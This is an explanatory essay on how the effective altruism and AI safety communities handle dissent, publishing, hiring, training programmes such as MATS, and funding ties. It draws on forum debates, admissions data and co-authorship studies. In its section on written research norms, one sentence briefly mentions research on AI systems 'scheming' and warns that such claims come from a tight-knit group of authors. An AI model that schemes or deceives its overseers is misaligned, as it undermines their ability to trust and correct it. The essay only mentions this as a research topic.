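Cremer and Kemp thought the approach also narrowed the choice of policies. Someone who believes that any good future needs very advanced technology will look for safe ways to build it, and will treat a permanent halt as a disaster. They asked why researchers who considered AI the greatest danger recommended research into safe AI more readily than a moratorium. They argued that governments had held back technology before, and the 1976 treaty against military weather modification seems to have curtailed work in that area. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of the distant future. They also wanted a more diverse field and a public say in which risks are worth taking.

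### Pressure not to publish

Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or How EA Deals with Critics*. She wrote that the paper was on version 28 and that she and Kemp had consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half because they expected scepticism. She said that many effective altruists had disagreed respectfully and improved the argument, but that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the work.

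According to Cremer, some senior scholars privately told her and Kemp that criticizing central figures in EA could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Largely for this reason, these scholars had tried to prevent the paper from coming out. Other people thanked the pair for taking the risk but asked not to be named. Cremer didn't name the scholars, to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't check what they said. One critic reasonably asked what "tried to prevent" meant and whether the threat to funding was real.

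Cremer wrote that she didn't know whether the fears were justified. In the discussion she added that the scholars had offered no convincing evidence for them, and that her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

Several funders soon replied. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to find money for serious criticism of EA's ideas. A grantmaker promised that publishing the paper wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. The head of EA Funds, a grantmaking body, also wanted to support critiques. Someone else wrote that whoever had warned the authors hadn't been speaking for Open Philanthropy.

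These promises are good evidence that the people who made them didn't want to punish the authors. But they don't solve the problem Cremer described, in which researchers lower down acted on a fear of funders that may have been mistaken. If a nervous colleague talks authors out of publishing a paper, even a tolerant funder never sees it. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a later post that cites this case, argues that critics find such promises hard to believe when few deep critiques get funding and grantmakers hold similar opinions. That is only weak evidence of bias, because we don't know how many good proposals the funders turned down, but authors deciding whether to publish don't know this either.

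### Disputes about the paper and its authors

In a prominent reply, one critic called the paper poorly argued because it tried to do too much. The critic complained that Cremer and Kemp had ignored the case for "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The critic also objected that they hadn't discussed how a democracy could represent people who don't exist yet. Cremer and Kemp answered that they had set out to list open questions, not to settle them. They said another reader had told them to narrow the paper to one section and also to widen it into a comparison with every alternative. The critic replied that pointing out unanswered questions is a way of arguing against a view, so Cremer and Kemp should have checked more carefully whether anyone had answered those questions.

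Readers also disputed Cremer and Kemp's treatment of Bostrom. He had argued that if technology makes it very likely that somebody will devastate civilisation, extreme policing and surveillance might be one of the few ways to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he argued such systems were needed. A commenter objected that Bostrom wasn't sure the premise was true and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, with a box on its policy implications, and that what mattered was how readers would take it. She had a point about the likely effect on policymakers, but the sentence in the paper was still misleading, despite a footnote acknowledging that some people read Bostrom's discussion as speculative.

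The most useful reply came from someone who makes grant recommendations. The paper had made this reader less sure that technological development is inevitable, and had persuaded them that more research is needed on how to influence it. But the reader doubted that the field's priorities depended on techno-utopian beliefs. Someone who wants 8 billion ordinary people to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and who values each future generation at only 1% of the present one, would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction. If a generation is 80 years, that is 1,250 generations, which together count for 12.5 times as much as everyone alive today.

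That argument is a good answer to the charge that only utopians should worry about extinction, but Cremer and Kemp didn't make that charge. They accepted that people with many different values have reason to prevent extinction. The argument is weaker when those people would choose different remedies, for example if some wanted to ban a technology that others wanted to build carefully.

A second dispute began when Émile P. Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, disclosed co-writing an earlier version of the paper. A commenter called the omission extremely deceptive and said the forum had already banned Torres when the paper was written. Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written an early draft and that she joined them in late 2020. She said the collaboration with Torres ended because she wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had published much of the draft separately.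 Later reviewers hadn't known about the collaboration, she added, so it couldn't explain their reactions.

She also admitted that she ended it partly because of Torres's reputation, since she expected many effective altruists to discount any argument with that name attached. Readers had some reason to want to know who had shaped the paper, because an author's motives can affect which evidence the paper includes. But Torres's involvement didn't make the arguments in version 28 any better or worse, and the attention to Torres is an example of what she had feared.

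Cremer's experience after publication was better than before it. In the same discussion, she wrote that effective altruists had so far been kind to her and seemed to care very much about hearing all arguments. Her later accounts are less friendly. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she recalled that disagreeing with some of the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said he had been wrong to give institutional safeguards a low priority. Cremer, who no longer spent her time on the EA Forum, wrote in a later comment there that she found it annoying that this admission had taken a collapse.

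Her proposals for the movement went further than the paper. She wanted to break up big funding bodies and give members more control over spending. One sympathetic reader asked who could break up a private foundation, and what most of the other proposals meant in practice. The basic objection, that the community doesn't own its donors' money, is in the title of a reply linked from the page for an interview with both authors on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023).

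### Standing, style and risk

The critics were in almost opposite positions. Karnofsky could recommend donations that the institute hoped to receive, so its leaders had a strong reason to listen carefully and reply politely. Cremer and Kemp needed the goodwill of the people they were criticising. By their own count, Cremer's institute had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky by then helped to run. Karnofsky worried that he might seem mean-spirited, while Cremer and Kemp worried about their future jobs and their employers' funding.

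Karnofsky also wrote the way LessWrong's members like people to write. He gave probabilities, said how confident he was, and explained what would change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of officially approved replies. He used one of Yudkowsky's lines against the institute, that the real rationalist is whoever is "currently smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Cremer and Kemp wrote an academic paper with long references and phrases such as "decidedly elitist", and Cremer's post warned that EA had to change to stay on "the right side of history". Some effective altruists found the paper hostile, while others thought it was too indirect. But Cremer also asked readers to judge arguments without regard to who made them, which closely matches the community's stated ideals.

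The two criticisms also had different targets. Karnofsky attacked some of the institute's central ideas about AI, but he shared its concern about human extinction and did not challenge the wider movement's ethics. An organisation can benefit from admitting that its accounts were a mess, and Muehlhauser gained admirers by doing so. Cremer and Kemp asked people to reconsider the values that had led many of them to choose their careers, and to share decisions with the public. Better administration couldn't meet those demands, and people would have resisted them even from someone with Karnofsky's standing.

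### Does good dissent get its reward?

Raemon claimed that well-argued dissent does well on LessWrong whether or not it fits the consensus. Karnofsky's post shows that this can happen even when the target is the site's founder, but the same post by a stranger might not have done as well. A stranger probably wouldn't have had the director's comments on a draft, and might not have got the director's attention at all.

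Cremer and Kemp's case doesn't refute the claim either. They published on a different forum nine years later, and the worst of what they reported happened in private, before any reader could vote. Supporters can attribute the resistance to the pair's low rank or their attack on the field's premises, while critics can attribute it to weaknesses in the paper. The two cases differ in rank, style and target, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

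The claim also risks being circular, because if members decide which dissent is good, they can explain any bad reception by saying that the criticism was poor. To test the claim, someone outside the community would have to judge the arguments without seeing the authors' names or the scores. Both of these criticisms were also published and became well known, while the people who privately agreed with Cremer but wouldn't sign their names left no posts to count.

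Another account in the same EA Forum discussion suggests that money may matter more than politeness or credentials. Michael Plant, a philosopher whose doctoral supervisors included Peter Singer, had been telling GiveWell about once a year since 2015 that it should take mental health and people's own reports of their happiness more seriously. He came to feel that its staff thought he was a crank. GiveWell began to engage properly around 2021, after his institute had shown how the idea would affect GiveWell's own calculations and, as he understood it, some of GiveWell's donors had asked GiveWell what it thought. A researcher at Open Philanthropy replied that he had studied the subject himself, found serious problems with the evidence, and simply disagreed. Plant answered his objections one by one, but wrote that he still wasn't sure exactly what they were, even after reading the conversation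 notes Open Philanthropy had published. He had found it harder to reply to GiveWell, because it hadn't stated its concerns clearly in public.

Karnofsky later dealt with criticism as a funder. In a reply collected in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he thanked some anonymous critics of EA and called it unfortunate that they felt the need to hide their names. He explained that a funder has to judge its applicants, but that he tried to do so without creating bad incentives. He had been able to sign his own criticism in 2012 because he wasn't asking the institute for anything.

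## Publishing, hiring and funding in AI safety research

In most sciences, newcomers earn recognition with a doctorate and peer-reviewed papers. AI safety researchers built a different route, partly because universities didn't take them seriously. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of language models, also spoke to Transformer and compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field responded by building a parallel system, in which young researchers can find training, money and readers without leaving it.

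A newcomer might start by posting on LessWrong, where the moderators hold first posts about AI to a higher standard. If established researchers like the work, they may promote it to the Alignment Forum. The newcomer can then apply to a training programme, work under a mentor for a few months, and use the mentor's recommendation to get a job or a grant. Each step depends on the good opinion of people already in the field.

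### Joining the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum has about 50 to 100 members, who can post and comment there without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. According to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member, "even if you are doing really great work". The moderators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work. They advise people who want to join to write a lot of good material on LessWrong and take part in the discussions. The FAQ describes a change made in August 2021 as recent, so its member count may be out of date.

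Non-members can also submit posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises to give a decision within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. In the meantime, the submission appears on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it.

Outsiders had a harder time taking part in the Alignment Forum before August 2021. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a complaint from that year, describes a researcher who had spent months on a review of interpretability research, with summaries of 70 papers. The review appeared on the forum, but the researcher wasn't a member and couldn't answer comments on it there. The researcher had applied three times and had reached the moderators only through a personal connection.

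A moderator apologised and said the problem with comments was a bug. He explained that the team didn't answer applications but kept them in mind for the next round of invitations, and that it almost never invited anyone it didn't trust a great deal. He compared members to curators rather than authors because they decide what other people see. He also said that nearly all the researchers the team consulted while planning the forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one.

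The researcher accepted the high bar but wanted examples of a record that would meet it, and warned against looking like an "old boys' club". In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the researcher added that it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum. Conferences are generally expected to be the slower and more bureaucratic option. The submission queue has since given outsiders a way to ask for a decision, but they still can't do much to become members except impress the existing ones.

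### Why some researchers didn't publish

Krueger asked a related question in *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post criticising safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies. He was then an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. The post condenses a few of his conversations with these researchers into a short dialogue.

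Krueger told them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They answered that this would be a lot of work, and that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. He pointed out that people they didn't know might have valuable expertise. They conceded this but said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire someone, they said they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concluded that funders should make funding conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess.

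He added, more cynically, that a researcher who doesn't publish has a "moat", because anyone interested in the subject has to talk to them and nobody more skilled can make their work obsolete. He said he was describing an incentive, not accusing anyone of bad motives. He described the dialogue as stylised, so it isn't evidence of how common these reasons were.

Many of the replies defended posting online. A researcher who had just moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called peer review an "insane slowdown" compared with getting comments on a post. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Another commenter on Krueger's post thought that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would halve the amount of real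 research. The same commenter had read neuroscience papers closely, then heard from their authors that hardly anyone else had, apart from collaborators and referees.

Conference reviews are often bad. Reviewers read dense technical papers without pay, and some now have ChatGPT do it. This has become common enough that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, expanded its ethics policy to condemn it. Even a machine-learning researcher who strongly agreed with Krueger called conference reviewing "atrocious".

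On the other side, one commenter argued that publication is a public good. The researcher does the work of writing a paper, but most of the benefit goes to people who can build on it, so researchers will publish too little if they consider only their own benefit. The commenter also warned that people can easily believe they are making progress when an outside reviewer would immediately see that the work had already been done. Another commenter had shown forum posts to machine-learning researchers, some of whom replied that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that.

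As a compromise, several people recommended posting a properly written preprint and skipping the conference. This answers most of the objection about speed. Outsiders may not check the work, but they can at least find and cite it.

The suggestion about moats was less convincing. A critic pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge readers. Another thought it much more likely that researchers exaggerate the drawbacks of academic publishing because they find it boring. Krueger's argument works better for ideas that nobody has posted anywhere, because people outside the conversation can't look them up. McLean (2024) observed in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts, that many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices.

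A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would come across. Some researchers therefore avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is one anonymous person's account, but if it's accurate, published papers are a poor guide to what staff would have liked to study.

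A good deal of safety research now reaches academic conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 conference papers on safety from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of them at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The count leaves out work that appeared only on forums and includes authors with no connection to LessWrong, so it doesn't show that the people Krueger spoke to changed their habits. But a later commenter on his post thought there had been significant movement in that direction over the previous two years.

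According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the field still has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and researchers often discuss the newest work in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. The founders of a planned alignment journal want to fill part of this gap. Their announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, calls peer review in the field fragmented and says reviewers have too little incentive to do good work.

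### Rediscovering known methods

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. It has attracted many newcomers to AI safety. Some researchers in natural language processing, an older field, complained to the publication Transformer that these newcomers don't engage much with mainstream conferences and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

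A student who learns the subject from forum posts, and whose mentor learned it the same way, may never come across a 2016 paper that uses different terms, and could therefore reinvent its method. A conference reviewer from the older field might recognise the method, but forum readers with the same background as the post's author probably won't. The article doesn't name a rediscovered method or say how often this has happened, so the complaint is better evidence of relations between the two groups than of how much work researchers have wasted.

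Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. In 2024, Saphra and a co-author described the attraction more cheerfully, writing that "There is free pizza," that students need advisers, and that funders need people to give grants to.

### Admission to MATS

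The best-known training programme is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors for a project lasting ten weeks or so, sometimes slightly longer. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists MATS and a similar programme, SPAR, as ways for newcomers to find a mentor for a first project.

MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to its *Summer 2025*. For summer 2026 it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research among the organisations involved. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced the programme's first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year.

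Most applicants don't get in. The following figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis that appears to be the programme's own:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
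| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Until recently each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants. In 2026 MATS reviewed them centrally for the first time, and language models did much of the early sorting. For people who wanted to do empirical research, the second stage used this formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

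MATS first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Suppose an epidemiologist scores 90 for research and a recent graduate who has worked on AI safety scores 60, and both score 70 on everything else. The epidemiologist's research score falls to 54, so the graduate wins overall by 65 points to 62. This may be the right choice for a short project, because the graduate can start sooner, but the adjustment makes it harder for the field to recruit experienced people who know things its members don't.

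Applicants could also name up to two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the referees into eight types, and the overview of the whole analysis, MATS (2026), reports that a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type most strongly associated with selection. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that such references also modestly predicted how mentors rated people once they were in the programme, but that other parts of the application accounted for most of the effect. So a referee inside the field may help someone get in without adding much information about how well they will do. The second result comes from a single cohort, so relying on it heavily would be unwise.

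Similarly, a coding test predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because most people with low scores never got in, so scores varied little among those who did. The ratings themselves partly reflect a general impression of each fellow, since mentors who thought well of someone tended to rate them highly on everything.

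The analysis also uncovered an unwritten rule against applications that look machine-written. Applicants seemed to do worse if Pangram, the detector LessWrong uses, flagged their text, although MATS had no sufficiently explicit policy on using AI. The analysis recommends writing one, partly for fairness. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about a quarter of the applicants had applied before and that they did better than first-timers, mostly because they were more likely to get through the early stages. They may have improved or learned what reviewers want.

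MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a sceptical post on the EA Forum, argues that such programmes' results may reflect whom they select rather than what they teach. In an alumni survey published by MATS, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. The survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group. The obvious group to use would be the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list, who nearly got in.

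### Funders and acquaintances

*Math for AI safety* names four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to a Transformer article. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but it is still quite critical of the field's dependence on a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, who also pay for much of the training of new researchers.

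The same few people often know each other in several capacities. Transformer gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. Christiano now heads safety at the US government's AI standards body and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties don't show that anyone acted improperly, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled them in good faith. But someone who wants to criticise METR may reasonably wonder how many potential employers and funders would hear about it.

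Employers rely on personal knowledge as well. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, an EA Forum discussion, attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers. An organisation that can't spare anyone to supervise a beginner wants someone who can work with little supervision, and the best evidence that a candidate can is that a trusted colleague has worked with them. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet.

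Hiring people they already know is sensible for individual employers but worse for the field as a whole. Suppose a team with one vacancy knows ten candidates, two of whom would be excellent. 200 strangers would also apply, ten of them excellent, but judging each application properly takes three hours. By hiring someone it knows, the team saves 600 hours and still gets an excellent researcher. But if every team does this, none of the ten excellent strangers finds a job.

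Funding can also favour some methods over others. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It adds that past grants have mainly gone to technical work. *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8% of the safety papers in its conference sample relied on automated measurements and only about 1% studied people. Cost is probably one reason, but computer scientists might prefer experiments on models even if both kinds of study cost the same.

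### Safety and ethics as separate circles

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased decisions and unfair treatment, while safety researchers focus more on losing control of powerful systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out how often the two groups work together. They selected these papers by searching more than 100,000 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then using a language model to discard irrelevant matches. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed.

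They then measured homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field:

homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) ÷ all links

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of links between authors stayed within one field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. These two figures are lower than the overall one because a cross-field link counts against both fields when they are measured separately, but only once in the total. All three figures fit if, out of every 100 links, about 47 are within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, roughly half of all links would have stayed within one, so 83.1% is a substantial separation.

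Just over half of the authors in this network had a mixed record, yet the percentages don't allow for a third group. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned these authors to the nearer side or left out their links. If they left out the links, the figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

Their other main finding is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. In the detailed results, the 5% refers to authors rather than papers, and 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the link between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide and arises because a few people in any research network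 have a great many co-authors. A better sign of the divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-author steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

The choice of keywords strongly affects the counts. A paper about stopping a chatbot from producing racist text could count as safety or ethics depending on the words its authors used. *Whose Safety?* classified conference papers from the same years and found almost twice as many on ethics as on safety, while Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, and so missed much of the work that safety researchers circulate fastest. They excluded authors with only one paper, who made up 78% of the total, so newcomers are mostly missing.

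Roytburg and Miller believe the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields study overlapping topics. They may be right, but co-authorship can't show why people work apart. Most researchers write papers with colleagues from their own laboratory, so two specialties with no quarrel might look just as separate. A comparison with another pair of fields, such as computer vision and language processing, would have helped.

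### A proposal for written norms

A field that relies on trust needs a way to catch errors made by trusted people. Navaie (2026) proposes eight written principles for this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release code and data unless that would be dangerous, report failed experiments, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result. Reviewers and funders could score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle.

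Navaie argues that safety research has to establish that something won't happen. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may be good enough for an ordinary product, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1%. Outside checks are even more important when researchers share an outlook. A paper on "scheming" by AI systems, quoted by Transformer, warned that most claims about it come from a small, tight-knit set of authors, and that people worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

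In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing any such check runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

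The measure is hard for a new paper to meet through replication, because other teams can usually replicate a result only after it appears. The paper could cite an outside audit instead, but few papers in any part of machine learning do, and Navaie acknowledges that independent replication is uncommon across the field too. The pilot is a reason to want more checking, but it doesn't show that safety researchers check results less than researchers in neighbouring fields do.

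Navaie also recognises that nobody wants to go first. A researcher who pays for a hostile replication will publish later than rivals who don't, and may have to report that the result did not replicate. Because there are so few funders, they could change this fairly quickly by paying for the replications.

### Deference among junior researchers

Trust-based selection works well for people who already have contacts. They hear about jobs early, and an email from a respected colleague can spare them a long application. Employers save time, and funders get a quick opinion from someone who understands the work. Newcomers who get a place with a good mentor also benefit, because they learn things that nobody has written down.

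Capable people who are unknown in the field lose the most, especially if they live far from Berkeley and London or have worked in another discipline. Some insiders also lose, because they depend on the approval of a mentor who may be wrong. In McLean's interviews, conducted in 2023 and early 2024, eight of the 17 experts said the field was too insular, and four said its members didn't think independently enough. One suspected that there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Another worried about "hero worship" of leading figures. A third thought newcomers too often looked for the "community-approved way" of doing things.

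These experts were describing other people, and nobody can easily observe whether someone else has thought an argument through. McLean chose them partly for their range of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer criticism of the organization. Still, senior people in a field have little to gain by saying that others in it follow them too readily.

Applicants to MATS had to rank the risks from AI, because MATS wanted to know whether they were applying for the right reasons. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a reference ordering. This rewards conformity, because someone who has memorised the usual order will do better than someone who has thought hard and reached an unusual one. The overview of the analysis calls the score a cheap and effective screen but warns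 against trusting it blindly.

Some newcomers take official guidance literally. One person who found the Alignment Forum's reading list in late 2021 started with the first item because it was at the top, found it a confusing introduction, and didn't realise there was much else to read. They later came to appreciate it, but suggested adding the newer courses.

The choice of mentors can reinforce all this. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows, but 87 prospective mentors had asked for a total of 223. *MATS mentor selection* says the programme wanted to base its decision on expert opinion about research directions, drawn from a range of perspectives within the field. This is probably better than leaving the decision to one administrator, but it also means established researchers help decide whose ideas new researchers learn.

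Deference makes agreement less informative. A funder has good reason to support a line of work if five researchers independently conclude that it is promising, but if four of them adopted the view from the fifth, the funder has heard only one opinion and may not know it. One of McLean's interviewees thought this was more worrying now that AI safety researchers have a prominent voice in government policy, because officials are even less able than funders to tell whether experts reached their views separately.

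## What scholars and reporters made of these communities

Members learn a community's norms by taking part, and after a few years they may stop noticing them. Outsiders notice more because so much seems odd to them, but people behave differently in front of visitors. A reporter for the M-A Chronicle, the student newspaper of Menlo-Atherton High School in California, visited a rationalist reading group in Berkeley whose event notices hint at a punishment for anyone who hasn't done the reading. When the punishment came up, a member said, "We have guests with us." The reporter learned that the group expected people to do the reading, but didn't find out what happened to those who hadn't or whether the threat was a joke.

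Researchers can partly avoid this problem by reading forum posts, since members mostly write those for each other. Anyone can also check a quotation years later. But posts leave out what members say in person. Ethnographers try to capture that by spending months with a community and watching whom members praise, ignore or correct. This helps them identify norms that members follow but can't state, though it works only as long as members keep letting them in. Reporters usually have days or weeks, but they will phone people on both sides of a quarrel and print things that members would rather keep private.

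*The Seeker's Game*, a set of short portraits of people in Berkeley, gives its subjects more control by letting them review the text and noting above each portrait whether they still stand by it. A newspaper would probably have printed only what they first said. A young AI safety researcher, called Hamlet in the text, carefully avoided asking stupid questions because he thought the community was full of elitism. He later weakened his endorsement of that account, perhaps because he had got to know people better or because he worried about how it would look.

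### The AI safety "epistemic community"

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, kept meeting people from this community at academic and industry events on AI while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She noticed that they were close-knit and weren't quite part of the mainstream. In 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to their causes, she and four colleagues at Princeton decided to study them. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people build and maintain this community through their social, intellectual and organisational practices.

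They began with 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's main careers site, and with the grants of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which they used to see who was working on AI safety. Navaie describes the result as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field, and a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, mentions a companion project on what alignment researchers do at work. Starting from one donor's grants is a practical way to study a scattered field, but it overrepresents the people that donor liked, and a sample chosen through shared funding is likely to show that people are connected.

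Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", which they define as a community with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The political scientist Peter Haas, who popularised the term in 1992, used it more narrowly, for networks of recognised experts such as the scientists who warned about the ozone layer. Members of these networks shared values, beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and pressed governments for the same policies.

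AI safety doesn't fit that last condition well. Some of its members want to halt the development of advanced AI, while others work for the companies building it. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed herself called the community very divided on regulation. The broader definition is easier to meet, but we can infer less from it about what the members would do with political power.

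### Careers, forecasts, papers and prizes

The study examines four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge. The first is its web forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by a rule that is roughly:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring, and neglectedness falls as more money goes to the problem. If spending on a problem rises from $50 million to $500 million and nothing else changes, an extra dollar does about a tenth as much good. Ahmed pointed out to Overthink that 80,000 Hours had promoted AI safety as neglected, and that it no longer was. Supporters could answer that the danger now looks larger or nearer, or that companies still spend far more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. But their case would then depend more on estimates of the danger, which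 come largely from the same community.

Many of these estimates appear in forecasting, the second site. Members predict when human-level AI will arrive and estimate the probability of catastrophe. Ahmed also described polling organisations, founded within the community, that supply the press and policymakers with figures on how many people fear AI. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that numbers make guesses look scientific applies here too, although a dated forecast can at least be shown to be wrong. In 2024 Ahmed said she was curious what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say once that time had passed. The first of those forecasts fall due in 2027.

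The third site is research. Members post papers on forums without peer review, and others build on them within days. The fourth is prize competitions. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose arguments substantially changed its estimates about AI. Few foundations would pay a stranger that much to prove them wrong, but entrants had to win by shifting the fund's probabilities, and someone who thought those probabilities were meaningless would have found that hard.

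According to Ahmed and colleagues, these practices reinforce one another. Their article opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and later realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments. The story illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how many people take that path. Ahmed gave a real counterexample in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast with contributors to the journal issue that included the article. Ahmed said some computer science professors had used FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant, so the money paid for research on the topic without necessarily making them believers.

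### How each side reads the other

Ahmed is critical of the people she studied. She told Overthink that many researchers consider work of this kind pseudoscientific and fearmongering. According to the notes for another podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community is propped up by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. But she also found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and she agreed with a friend who didn't want to discard everything they were working on.

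The study appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday with a similar outlook. In *Introduction for the special issue*, its editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that a small group of industrialists constrains what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. They told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers thought they were too negative or generalised too much about people. The contributors reviewed one another's work in what Metcalf called "a supportive peer review process".

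Critics say much the same about AI safety, where people who share an outlook assess each other's papers. The editors may be right that the earlier reviewers were protecting their own field. But "too generalizing about people" is also a reasonable objection to a study of a large and divided community, and reviewers with the same political concerns are less likely to raise it.

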